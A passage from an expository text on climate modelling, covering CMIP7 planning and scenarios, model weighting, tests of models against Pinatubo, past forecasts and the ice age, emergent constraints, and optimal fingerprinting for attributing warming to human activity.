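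Finding the component responsible does not always lead to a fix. Cess's group warned that the cloud feedback depends on everything in a climate model that moves heat and moisture, so modellers can't simply replace the cloud component. A more realistic component can also make the results worse, because the old one may have concealed an error elsewhere. Only one climate model in CMIP6 explicitly represented the microbes that break down organic matter in soil, and its simulated soil carbon was among the least accurate.

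### CMIP7 in late 2026

CMIP6 overloaded many modelling centres, which tried to finish all the simulations requested by 22 projects in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment. CMIP7 therefore no longer approves whole projects. It works with 40 projects that set their own timetables, and it has chosen a small set of optional experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, for the next IPCC reports. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, expect more than 30 centres to contribute over 5 million gigabytes of data.

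The historical simulations now run to the end of 2021 instead of 2014, which gives researchers seven more years to compare with observations. More climate models also take CO2 emissions as input and calculate how much stays in the air. Emissions are closer to what governments control, but this calculation adds another source of error. In CMIP6 simulations run this way, CO2 in 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high.

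Every group must also describe its climate model in a standard form before it can publish data. The systems for collecting these descriptions in CMIP5 and CMIP6 arrived late, and researchers had to work out how climate models differed from scattered papers. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) describes new software that compares a model's output with observations soon after a group submits it.

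The timetable is tight. The archive opened to CMIP7 data in early June 2026, about three weeks later than planned. At a seminar on 16 November, researchers from the Met Office and two German institutes discussed results from simulations that groups had submitted or were about to submit. EERIE, a European project on climate models detailed enough to simulate ocean eddies, lists the seminar in *All things CMIP7* (2026). CLIVAR, an international programme of ocean and climate research, has organised a three-day meeting in January 2027 to analyse whatever is available by then. It hopes papers will follow before an IPCC deadline of 15 March. In May 2026 governments had still not agreed when the IPCC should publish its reports.

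### The retirement of RCP8.5

Climate models cannot predict how much coal people will burn, so CMIP gives every group the same scenarios, each a possible course of emissions through the century. CMIP5 included RCP8.5, named after its forcing in 2100 of 8.5 watts per square metre, more than twice that of doubled CO2. CMIP6 had a similar scenario, SSP5-8.5. A strong forcing is useful to researchers because the climate's response stands out from internal variability. But many studies and news reports treated RCP8.5 as the expected future without new climate policies, although it was near the top of what the scenario researchers thought possible.

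CMIP7 has dropped it. According to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), the seven new scenarios lead to between 1.6 and 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C in CMIP6. The highest has about half the total CO2 emissions of its predecessor. A middle scenario that continues present policies reaches 2.9°C. The bottom of the range rose slightly because keeping warming below 1.5°C throughout is no longer considered plausible. In the lowest scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C.

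President Donald Trump posted about the change on 16 May 2026, making claims that Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* judged false, and others used the change to attack the IPCC. But the scenarios come from ScenarioMIP, a group of researchers within CMIP, not from the IPCC. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2026), one of the more serious critics, points out that much of climate research and policy relied for 15 years on the scenarios that CMIP7 now calls implausible. In July he noted that the final version of the new high scenario had lower emissions than the draft published in April.

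In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) replied that scenarios are normally updated in this way before a new round of simulations, and accused people who described it differently of bad faith. The scenarios' designers explain that renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. The Associated Press's *FACT FOCUS* (2026) reports a similar defence from other climate scientists.

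That explains why RCP8.5 is implausible now, but does not show that it was a reasonable forecast in 2011. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* concedes that nobody can know where emissions would have gone without the recent growth of clean energy, and says it is wrong to assume that the world was on the RCP8.5 path. Pielke therefore has a good case against studies that presented RCP8.5 results for 2100 as the expected future. The simulations are still useful because researchers can examine them when they reach 2 or 3°C of warming, as Hausfather's group recommended for the hot models.

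The change also has no bearing on climate sensitivity, because emissions are an input to climate models. The 3.3°C figure is a central estimate from a simple climate emulator. The high scenario could still exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than expected or the land and ocean absorb less CO2, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. Even the middle scenario has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

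### Shared code and shared mistakes

Agreement among 30 climate models does not by itself confirm a result, because modellers borrow code from one another. In 2013 Reto Knutti and colleagues grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were, and the result looked like a family tree, with related models close together. CESM, a US climate model, has descendants in Norway and China as well as in the United States. Averaging the results of related models will not remove an error they share, and the same is true of two studies of climate sensitivity that rely on the same faulty assumption.

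Unrelated climate models can share errors too, perhaps because their developers use the same theories and similar grid sizes. One example may be the uneven warming of the tropical seas, which climate models generally miss. In the Pacific, the observed trends are at the edge of the CMIP6 range or outside it, and on average the climate models produce the opposite contrast between east and west. Even if internal variability explains the difference, the agreement among climate models was a poor guide to the observed warming.

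One remedy is to weight the climate models. A common formula gives climate model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

where Dᵢ is the distance between its output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between its output and that of another climate model j. The sum covers all the other climate models. The top line penalises a poor match with observations, and the bottom line penalises close relatives. The researcher chooses the two σ values, which set how quickly the penalties take effect.

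For example, three climate models might match observations equally well, but two are identical, with a sensitivity of 4.0°C, and the third is very different, with a sensitivity of 2.5°C. The distance S between the identical models is zero, so the denominator for each is 1 + 1 = 2. The denominator for the third is close to 1. The weights are therefore about a quarter, a quarter and a half, which lowers the average sensitivity from 3.5°C with equal weights to about 3.25°C.

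Models that share code do not always behave alike, however. The atmosphere in NorESM2, the Norwegian descendant, is very close to the one in CESM2, yet one version of NorESM2 has a sensitivity of 2.5°C and CESM2 has 5.2°C. Counting them as one model because they share code would discard information. Weights based on output avoid this problem, but they depend on which outputs the researcher compares, since two models may produce the same pattern of warming but different rainfall. Dunne and colleagues cite studies in which adding more measures of quality made the models harder to tell apart, until the weights were nearly arbitrary. Weighting also cannot correct an error that every model shares.

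The set of climate models also depends on which governments could afford one and which groups chose to take part, rather than on a sampling design. So if 20 out of 30 climate models predict a wetter Spain, that does not make the probability two in three. The planners of CMIP7 considered selecting climate models in advance to get a more balanced set, but decided against it because nobody knows how a new climate model will respond until it has run the experiments. They suggest instead that centres look at the early results and submit versions of their models that fill gaps in the set.

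Another remedy is for one centre to run the same climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The physics is identical in every run, so any differences come from internal variability. With only one run from each centre, a researcher cannot tell whether two climate models respond differently to CO2 or just simulated different weather. For studies of what caused past warming, CMIP7 asks for at least three historical runs from each climate model. It recommends starting them from points about 20 years apart in the control run, so that they begin at different stages of the ocean's slow variations. A large ensemble from one climate model measures internal variability well, but every run has that model's faults.

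### What it costs the laboratories

In 2020 Ludovic Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argued that CMIP had begun to shape climate research as well as support it. A centre that spends years preparing simulations for a CMIP phase has less time for other kinds of climate model and for questions that do not fit the protocol. People who run CMIP largely accept this. Dunne and colleagues say that modelling centres do most of the work, while those who analyse the output get much of the credit. Durack and colleagues report a concern that CMIP's services to outside users take money from research that might produce better climate models.

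The download figures suggest that some of the work was unnecessary. Sixteen of the 322 experiments in CMIP6, mostly the entry experiments and future scenarios, accounted for about 90% of recorded downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since a specialised experiment may answer an important question for a few experts. But most users would have lost little if CMIP6 had been far smaller.

Some climate scientists want permanent services to take over the routine simulations, as weather services produce forecasts, so that laboratories are free to experiment. Dunne and colleagues reply that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the climate models and infrastructure to do this.

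## Testing climate models without a second planet: Pinatubo, old forecasts and ancient climates

Thirty climate models can agree and all be wrong, so researchers must also compare them with the real climate. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that even a perfect match would not prove a model true. People can prove a statement only inside a closed system, such as mathematics, where they have fixed the meaning of every symbol. But the Earth is an open system, where modellers know many of the properties only roughly and something they left out can always change the result.

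### Verification and adequacy for purpose

Oreskes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a writer who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the writer at home working cannot conclude that it is raining, because the writer may have stayed in anyway. Similarly, a model can predict correctly for the wrong reasons. Two of its errors may cancel, and often nobody can tell. Agreement with observations still supports a model, and the support is stronger when the observations are numerous and varied. They call this support "confirmation" and say that it is always partial. They say the same of many biological, economic and artificial-intelligence models.

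The logical point applies to every scientific theory, as they acknowledge, so it is no special reason to distrust climate models. Their evidence from groundwater models is more worrying. Hydrologists had adjusted these models until they matched past measurements, then used them to make predictions. In a review of five cases where researchers later checked the predictions, none had been accurate. Climate modellers also tune their models, so a good match with the past could mislead them in the same way.

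Climate models are known to be partly false, since the real atmosphere does not consist of boxes 100 kilometres wide. The philosopher Wendy Parker therefore prefers to ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, meaning that people who use it in a particular way are very likely to achieve that purpose. A climate model without ocean currents can't predict how the currents will change, but it may give a good estimate of the eventual warming from doubled CO2.

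Climate models are often used to estimate the climate of 2100 under several emissions scenarios, at most one of which will happen. Researchers therefore have to test a model on a different task and argue that success there is relevant. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists further obstacles, including scarce observations and the difficulty of judging one part of a model separately from the rest. An indirect test is most useful if a model that was wrong about the effect of CO2 would probably fail it.

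### The Pinatubo forecast

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in June 1991 and put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed droplets of sulphuric acid that reflected sunlight, and winds spread them around the world. The eruption gave climate scientists a large forcing that satellites could measure and that would fade within a few years.

James Hansen's group at NASA used data presented at a meeting in Washington that September to estimate that the forcing would be about 1.7 times that of El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. They put the estimate into the climate model they had used for greenhouse projections in 1988. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin in late 1991, peak in late 1992 and outweigh a developing El Niño, and that record warmth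 would return later in the decade. It also estimated the effect on the date of the cherry blossom. In June 1992, before anyone knew the outcome, The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* presented the forecast as a test of the climate model.

The group predicted a cooling of about half a degree, and by the end of 1992 temperatures were close to that forecast, according to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*. There had been good reason to think the forecast too large, because the five biggest eruptions since about 1880, including Pinatubo, cooled the surface by only about a quarter of a degree on average, whereas climate models typically gave half a degree for eruptions of that size. The forecasters, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (1996), later reported in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* that the simulated cooling was somewhat too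 strong and that the stratosphere stayed warm longer than predicted. Record warmth did return later in the 1990s.

The forecast showed that the climate model could turn a measured forcing into roughly the right short-term change in temperature, but it was a weak test of climate sensitivity. A simple calculation shows why. If a steady forcing cools only the upper ocean, then after t years

cooling = (F/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt/C))

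where F is the size of the forcing, λ is the size of α (the change in the planet's energy balance per degree), and C is the heat needed to change the upper ocean's temperature by one degree. Suppose the forcing is 3 watts per square metre for one year and then stops, and C is 6.5 watt-years per square metre per degree, about right for the top 70 metres of the sea.

| Climate sensitivity (°C) | Cooling after one year (°C) | Average cooling over 4.5 years (°C) |
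|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3.0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 4.9 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The cooling after one year is nearly the same in every row because it depends mostly on the forcing and on how much water has to cool. The longer average is more informative because feedbacks matter more during the recovery, which is slower in a more sensitive climate. It is still a poor way to tell a sensitivity of 3.0°C from one of 4.9°C, because a single El Niño can shift the average by nearly as much as that difference in sensitivity does.

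### The water vapour test

The eruption was more useful for testing the water vapor feedback. Manabe and Wetherald had assumed in 1967 that relative humidity stays about the same when the temperature changes, which roughly doubles the warming from CO2. Some scientists still disputed this in the 1990s because they suspected that the upper air might not become moister as the planet warmed. If the assumption was right, the air should have contained less water vapor as it cooled after Pinatubo.

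*Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, 2002) reports that atmospheric water vapour fell by about 3% when the cooling peaked at half a degree. That is 6% per degree, close to the rate at which cooling reduces how much vapour air can hold. Estimates of vapour in the upper air were less reliable, so the group compared the simulation directly with the infrared radiation that satellites receive from those heights. If the upper air had not dried, the temperature inferred from this radiation would have fallen by about 0.8°C, more than twice the observed drop.

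They then repeated the simulation with the feedback switched off. Water vapour could still change, but the changes no longer affected the infrared radiation.

| June 1991 to December 1995 | Average cooling (°C) |
|---|---|
| Satellite measurement | 0.30 |
| Same, with the effect of El Niño removed | 0.33 ± 0.03 |
| Simulation with water vapour feedback | 0.31 |
| Simulation without it | 0.19 |

The measured temperatures came from Spencer and Christy's satellite record as it stood before its 2005 correction, but the correction was too small to matter over four and a half years.

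Soden and colleagues acknowledge that another feedback, such as one from clouds, could have strengthened the cooling by the same amount. But that would require the observed drying to have had little effect on the planet's radiation, which would be hard to explain. Del Genio (2002), in *The dust settles on water vapor feedback*, agreed that the result made a substantial water vapour feedback likely for greenhouse warming too. The test can't evaluate cloud feedbacks, because the climate model used fixed clouds. An eruption also reduces sunlight for a few years, whereas CO2 traps infrared radiation for centuries, so slow feedbacks had no time to appear.

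### Marking the old forecasts

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence range for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates included zero. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

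A projection can fail because the climate model is wrong or because its authors misjudged future emissions. To separate these, the group calculated how much warming each projection gave per unit of forcing, and scaled the result to a doubling of CO2:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Suppose a projection had 0.9°C of warming with a forcing of 1.8 watts per square metre, but the world warmed by 0.6°C with a forcing of 1.2. The projection was 50% too warm, yet the implied response to doubled CO2 is 1.85°C in both cases, so the whole error came from the forcing. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The method doesn't require rerunning the old climate models, but it works only if warming is roughly proportional to forcing. That assumption fails when the forcing suddenly levels off, as it did in one of Hansen's 1988 scenarios, which was one of the three projections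 inconsistent with observations.

The scenario that Hansen called the most plausible in 1988 overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics have often attacked it. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that it also overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about 21%. That error is within the margin of error, so the projection passes the test, but emissions do not explain all of the overestimate.

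Some of the early successes also depended on luck. Several projections from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, so they gave too much warming for each unit of forcing. They also left out every forcing except CO2, so their total forcing was too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. Oreskes and colleagues had warned about errors that cancel in this way, but here the group could detect them because it had separate estimates of the forcing. Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the temperature record very well but failed once the group took forcing into account.

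The comparison could also expose a bad climate model. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection, from the paper that warned of an ice age, gave too little warming by either measure. But a fairly wide range of responses passes the test, because researchers know the total forcing since 1970 only roughly, mainly due to aerosols. Several of the early projections came from simple energy calculations that took a value for climate sensitivity from elsewhere. Their success is good evidence that the value was about right and that global temperature follows forcing in a simple way, but it doesn't show whether a modern climate model simulates regional rainfall correctly.

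### The ice age that exposed a climate model

The world has warmed by about a degree since 1970, and ancient climates differed from today's by much more. The last ice age is the best-documented case. Researchers give a climate model the CO2 level, ice sheets and Earth's orbit of about 21,000 years ago, then compare the simulated temperatures with estimates from the chemistry of fossils and sediments. Developers usually tune their models to the present climate, so a model can fail this test even if it matches recent observations.

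CESM2, the US climate model with a sensitivity above 5°C, reproduced twentieth-century warming well and simulated many features of today's climate better than its predecessor did. Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it for the ice age and reported in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) that the simulated planet cooled by more than 11°C. Geological evidence suggests about 4.4 to 6.8°C. They concluded that CESM2's sensitivity was probably too high. Its match to the twentieth century may have come from exaggerating both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols.

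Zhu and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the cloud code at a time. These simulations used a coarser grid and lasted only 100 years, so the standard version cooled less than before.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All cloud formulas from the older version | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| No cap on the number of ice crystals | 6.9 | 5.0 |
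| Shorter time step for cloud processes | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| No cap, and shorter time step | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The code had inappropriately limited the number of ice crystals in a cloud, which left the clouds with too little ice. As the clouds warmed, less ice could turn into reflective droplets, so this process slowed the warming too little. The team removed the limit and shortened the time step, and the new version still reproduced the warming of the twentieth century. Both versions had therefore passed the same modern test despite having very different sensitivities, and only the ancient climate distinguished them.

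The team used the ice age to choose the repair, so it can no longer serve as an independent test of the repaired version, but warm periods still can. The standard version had also made the climates of about 3 million and 50 million years ago too warm, so the evidence of its failure did not rest on a single set of fossils.

An ice age is an imperfect guide to greenhouse warming, however, because ice sheets over North America and Europe cooled the higher latitudes especially strongly, and feedbacks there amplify temperature changes more than elsewhere. Vincent Cooper and colleagues allowed for this in 2024 and got a lower estimate of climate sensitivity from the ice age, with a median of 2.4°C. Adding the other lines of evidence gave 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5°C. Ancient climates are therefore useful for identifying climate models that are far too sensitive, but finer judgements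 depend on how well researchers can reconstruct where the cooling happened.

### Emergent constraints

Researchers can use Pinatubo and the ice age to test climate models one at a time. With several dozen models, they can also look for a relation between how each model simulates something observable today and how much future change it projects. If the relation is reliable, measuring the observable quantity narrows the estimate of the future change. Climate scientists call this an emergent constraint. The IPCC used such constraints as its fourth line of evidence on climate sensitivity.

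The best-known success is *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (Hall and Qu, 2006). It found that the strength of the feedback from melting snow varied threefold among climate models. The same process happens within a few weeks every spring, when the land warms, the snow melts and the ground gets darker. The strength of the feedback in a model's spring correlated nearly perfectly with its strength under global warming.

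Suppose that in one climate model the land reflects 0.6 percentage points less sunlight for each degree of spring warming, and in another 1.8 points, and that each model shows the same value for warming over the coming century. If satellites measure 1.1 points in the real spring, the future value is probably near 1.1 too. Most climate models fell outside the observed range, so their developers could work on correcting the error and check it every year. The relation between the spring and future values also had an obvious physical reason. Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found this relation as strong in the newer climate models as in the older ones. A similar relation for sea ice was slightly weaker.

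Constraints on overall climate sensitivity have done much worse. Lutsko (2020), in *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?*, describes two kinds: those that compare simulated and observed warming over recent decades, and those that use how clouds respond to temperature from month to month or year to year. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, tested 11 published constraints on the CMIP6 models, which nobody had used to derive them. Nearly all became weaker, many of them much weaker, and the ranges they gave for sensitivity were 51% wider on average. Schlund and colleagues also mention that Caldwell and colleagues tested five older constraints on CMIP5 in 2018, and only one passed.

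Chance may explain some of these failures. Among 20 independent climate models, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation stronger than 0.44 about one time in twenty. A researcher who tries 100 quantities can therefore expect about five that seem to predict sensitivity but do not. If the 20 models are really ten pairs of nearly identical models, the chance rises to about one in five, and the researcher can expect about 20 such quantities.

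Not every failed constraint was a coincidence, though. The cloud formulas changed between CMIP5 and CMIP6, and some of the newer climate models have a high sensitivity because of clouds that the older constraints did not measure. Schlund and colleagues conclude that a constraint should have a physical mechanism that researchers can check separately, and that it constrains the process it measures rather than sensitivity as a whole. The snow result has such a mechanism, but it constrains only the snow feedback, which is a small part of the total.

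### Where climate models fail today

Between 1979 and 2020, the surface of the eastern equatorial Pacific cooled slightly while the western Pacific warmed. The Southern Ocean around Antarctica also cooled. Climate models generally simulate warming in both regions that cooled. In 2022, Robert Wills and colleagues compared the observations with large ensembles from 16 climate models and found differences that had less than a 5% chance of arising from internal variability.

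One proposed explanation is that most climate models leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Antarctica. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so it stays at the surface and keeps warmer water below from rising. The ozone hole has also changed the winds over the Southern Ocean, and the Southern Ocean's cooling may have spread to the tropical Pacific. Another possibility is that climate models underestimate slow internal variability, in which case the 5% figure is too low.

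This failure weakens regional forecasts most. The temperature contrast across the Pacific affects rainfall from Peru to East Africa, so a climate model that gets this contrast wrong is not adequate for predicting drought there over the next few decades. The failure also weakens estimates of climate sensitivity that rely on models to predict how the pattern of warming will change. It does not cast doubt on the forcing from CO2 or the water vapour feedback, which researchers have tested in other ways.

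The years 2023 and 2024 were unexpectedly hot, at about 1.45 and 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization. Gavin Schmidt wrote in *Nature* in March 2024 that 2023 had been about 0.2°C warmer than climate scientists expected, and that none of the usual explanations was large enough to account for the difference.

El Niño accounts for part of it. Shiv Priyam Raghuraman and colleagues searched climate simulations without outside forcing for a jump as large as the 0.29°C between 2022 and 2023. They found one in only 1.6% of cases, but in 10.3% when an El Niño followed a long La Niña, as it did in 2023. So climate models can produce such a jump, but it is unusual even when an El Niño follows a long La Niña. Cleaner ship fuel and a more active sun probably added a few hundredths of a degree each. The Hunga Tonga eruption of January 2022 increased water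 vapour in the stratosphere by about 10%, but later calculations suggest that its aerosols offset the resulting warming.

Helge Goessling and colleagues identified a more worrying possible explanation in late 2024. The Earth had reflected a record low share of sunlight in 2023, mainly because there was less low cloud over the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes, and they calculated that this could account for the missing 0.2°C. Low cloud had been declining for several years. The decline could be internal variability, in which case the clouds will return. Cleaner air could be the cause, which would support Hansen's high estimate of the cooling from aerosols. Or warming itself could be reducing the cloud, which would favour a climate sensitivity in the upper part of the accepted range.

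A miss of 0.2°C in one year is weak evidence about whether climate models can adequately estimate warming over a century, because they were never good at predicting individual years. The loss of cloud matters more, because cloud feedback has caused most of the disagreement since 1979. Researchers will need more years of satellite data to identify the cause. If cleaner air is responsible, the loss should be greatest downwind of the ships and factories that cut their pollution.

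## Fingerprint studies: how recent warming was attributed to human activity

Climate scientists identified the cause of recent warming by studying where and when it occurred. The global average temperature was not enough to identify the cause, because greenhouse gases, a brighter sun and internal variability can all raise it. But each of these should warm some heights, regions and decades more than others. The pattern expected from one cause is called its fingerprint.

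In 1979, Klaus Hasselmann, the founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, worked out how to search for such a pattern in noisy data. He shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics with Manabe, partly for this work.

### Searching for a known pattern

A record of temperatures at thousands of places and dates varies by chance in thousands of ways, so a researcher who asks only whether the whole record looks unusual will probably miss a real change. Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack. The search is much easier if a climate model supplies the pattern in advance, because the researcher then has to measure only how strongly that pattern appears. Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, draws a parallel with the detection of gravitational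 waves, which physicists could pick out of the noise because they had calculated beforehand what to look for.

Hasselmann also realised that some parts of the record deserve more weight than others. If g is the predicted pattern, the best filter for finding it is

f = C⁻¹g

where C records how much each measurement fluctuates by itself and how the measurements fluctuate together. When they fluctuate independently, the formula divides each part of the pattern by the variance of the noise there. Quiet parts of the climate therefore count for more than noisy ones, even if the predicted change is no larger.

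Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, wrote the method as a regression:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

Here y is the observed change, each x is the fingerprint of one cause, and u is internal variability. Each β is a scaling factor, the number by which a researcher multiplies a simulated response to match the observations. A factor near one means the climate model's response is about the right size, and a factor of 0.5 means it is twice as strong as the observed one. If a factor's uncertainty range includes zero, the researcher has not detected that cause, which may be absent or too weak to see.

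Detection means showing that internal variability alone cannot explain a change. Attribution also requires showing that the change fits the proposed cause and no plausible alternative. As Hasselmann pointed out in 1997, nobody can exclude every conceivable alternative, so researchers first have to use physics to narrow the list.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, with temperature changes in degrees.

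| | Lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Greenhouse gas fingerprint | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Solar fingerprint | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Someone who had only the first column could explain the warming without greenhouse gases, by assuming that the climate responded to the sun 1.6 times as strongly as the climate model predicted. The second column excludes this, because a brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere too. With G for the greenhouse scaling factor and S for the solar one, the two equations are

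0.9G + 0.5S = 0.8

−1.1G + 0.3S = −1.0

and the solution is G = 0.90 and S = −0.02. The greenhouse response is about a tenth weaker than simulated, and the sun contributed almost nothing.

Noise makes both answers less certain. Suppose internal variability typically shifts each observed value by 0.2 degrees, independently of the other. The 90% range for G is then 0.67 to 1.14, which includes one and excludes zero. The range for S is −0.59 to 0.55, which includes zero. The researcher has detected an effect from greenhouse gases but not from the sun, and cannot rule out a solar effect half as strong as the climate model predicted.

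A researcher with two measurements can choose how to weight them when fitting one fingerprint, but not when fitting two. Suppose the researcher looks only for the greenhouse gas fingerprint, and that temperature typically fluctuates by 0.4 degrees in the lower atmosphere and 0.1 degrees in the stratosphere. An ordinary fit, which weights both measurements equally, gives 0.90 ± 0.19. Hasselmann's weights give 0.91 ± 0.09, about half the uncertainty.

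That gain depends on knowing how large the noise is. If the stratosphere actually fluctuates by 0.3 degrees, the true uncertainty of the weighted estimate is 0.26, which is almost three times what the researcher reports and larger than a correct weighting would give.

### The evidence behind "discernible"

In 1990 the IPCC expected that researchers would need at least a decade to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. Its next assessment, which governments approved in late 1995, concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". *On human fingerprints of climate change* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compares the two statements. The later statement caused a dispute over how the chapter had been edited, but it was based on new fingerprint studies.

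Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led one fingerprint study, *A Search for Human Influences on the Thermal Structure of the Atmosphere* (1996). His group compared weather-balloon temperatures from 1963 to 1987 with simulations that included CO2, sulphate aerosols and the loss of stratospheric ozone. They calculated the similarity between the observed and simulated patterns of temperature change by latitude and height, and found that it increased over the period. They thought human activity was probably partly responsible, but warned that estimates of natural variability were uncertain.

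Critics objected that the result looked weaker in a longer balloon record, particularly because of temperatures in the Southern Hemisphere. But Allen and Tett still found a warming lower atmosphere and a cooling stratosphere when they compared 1961–80 with 1986–95. They also pointed out that a correlation measures whether two patterns have the same shape, so a climate model that warms twice as much as the real world can score as well as one that warms by the right amount.

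Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues (1996), in *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method*, applied Hasselmann's weights to surface temperatures. They took the greenhouse fingerprint from a simulation of future warming, where the signal is strong. They used one set of unforced simulations to choose the weights and another to test the result, because weights chosen to suppress the noise in one simulation make that simulation's variability look too small. They estimated a 2.5 to 5% chance that the latest 20- and 30-year trends were natural. *Detection of anthropogenic climate change using a fingerprint method* estimated the probability at less than 5% and gave the same warning about natural variability.

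The IPCC's cautious wording looks about right in hindsight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, repeated the fingerprint analysis with today's data and a better statistical method, but cut off the record at the date of each IPCC assessment. They could not detect human influence in the record up to 1990, could just detect it by 1995, and found it clearly from 2000 onwards. An older method detected it in all these periods, but they think that method probably overstated the confidence of its early detections.

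### Checking the leftover variability

Allen and Tett worried about how researchers estimated internal variability. Researchers cut a climate model's control run into segments as long as the observed record and treat each segment as a sample of what the climate might do by itself. Even a run of 1,000 or 2,000 years provides far fewer independent segments than there are measurements to describe, so researchers keep only the strongest patterns of variability in the simulation.

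The more patterns researchers keep, the smaller the uncertainty appears, whether or not the extra patterns are realistic. Hasselmann's method gives the most weight to the patterns that vary least, and climate models tend to produce too little variability over small areas. The method can therefore rely most heavily on small-scale patterns whose variability the model underestimates.

Allen and Tett's check uses what remains after a researcher subtracts the scaled fingerprints from the observations. If the simulated variability is realistic, these leftovers should be about as large as the control run implies. The researcher divides each squared leftover by its simulated variance and adds up the results. With ten patterns of variability and two fingerprints, the total should be about 8, and should exceed 15.5 only one time in twenty. Suppose the total is 9, and the researcher adds an eleventh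 pattern in which the climate model fluctuates by only 0.02 degrees but the leftover is 0.1 degrees. That pattern adds 25, bringing the total to 34, which fails the test, so the researcher should go back to ten patterns.

They applied the method to balloon temperatures from 1961 to 1995, using a British climate model. They detected the effect of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined effect of sulphate aerosols and ozone loss was less clear. The size of the greenhouse signal implied a climate sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.4°C, though the upper end could be up to 25% too low.

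Passing the check does not prove that the simulated variability is right. If the real climate had a natural fluctuation with the same pattern as greenhouse warming, the regression would count it as greenhouse warming, and none of it would be left over for the check to detect. Because the check combines variability over large and small areas, a climate model with too much over large areas can also pass despite having too little over small ones.

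### How much of the warming is human

Researchers can estimate how many degrees of warming a cause contributed by multiplying its scaling factor by the warming in single-cause simulations, which CMIP supplies. In 2021, the IPCC used this method and others to estimate that human activity had warmed the surface by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, compared with observed warming of 1.06°C. Li and colleagues used data up to 2020 and a version of the temperature record with slightly more warming.

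| Cause | IPCC, 2021 (°C, likely range) | Li and colleagues (°C, 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All human influence | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.01 to 1.25 |
| Greenhouse gases | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.70 to 2.11 |
| Other human causes, mainly aerosols | −0.8 to 0.0 | −0.89 to −0.42 |
| Sun and volcanoes | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

In both columns, the total is better known than its main parts. A regression has trouble separating greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling. If it overestimates one, it tends to overestimate the other, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. Li and colleagues averaged the climate models' responses and treated the average as a single model, so their narrow ranges leave out some of the differences between models.

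Regional results are weaker. Li and colleagues detected human influence in most of the regions they studied, though not in New Zealand. The climate models overestimated the response in northeastern North America, the Russian Arctic, the Tibetan Plateau and part of South America.

### The cooling stratosphere

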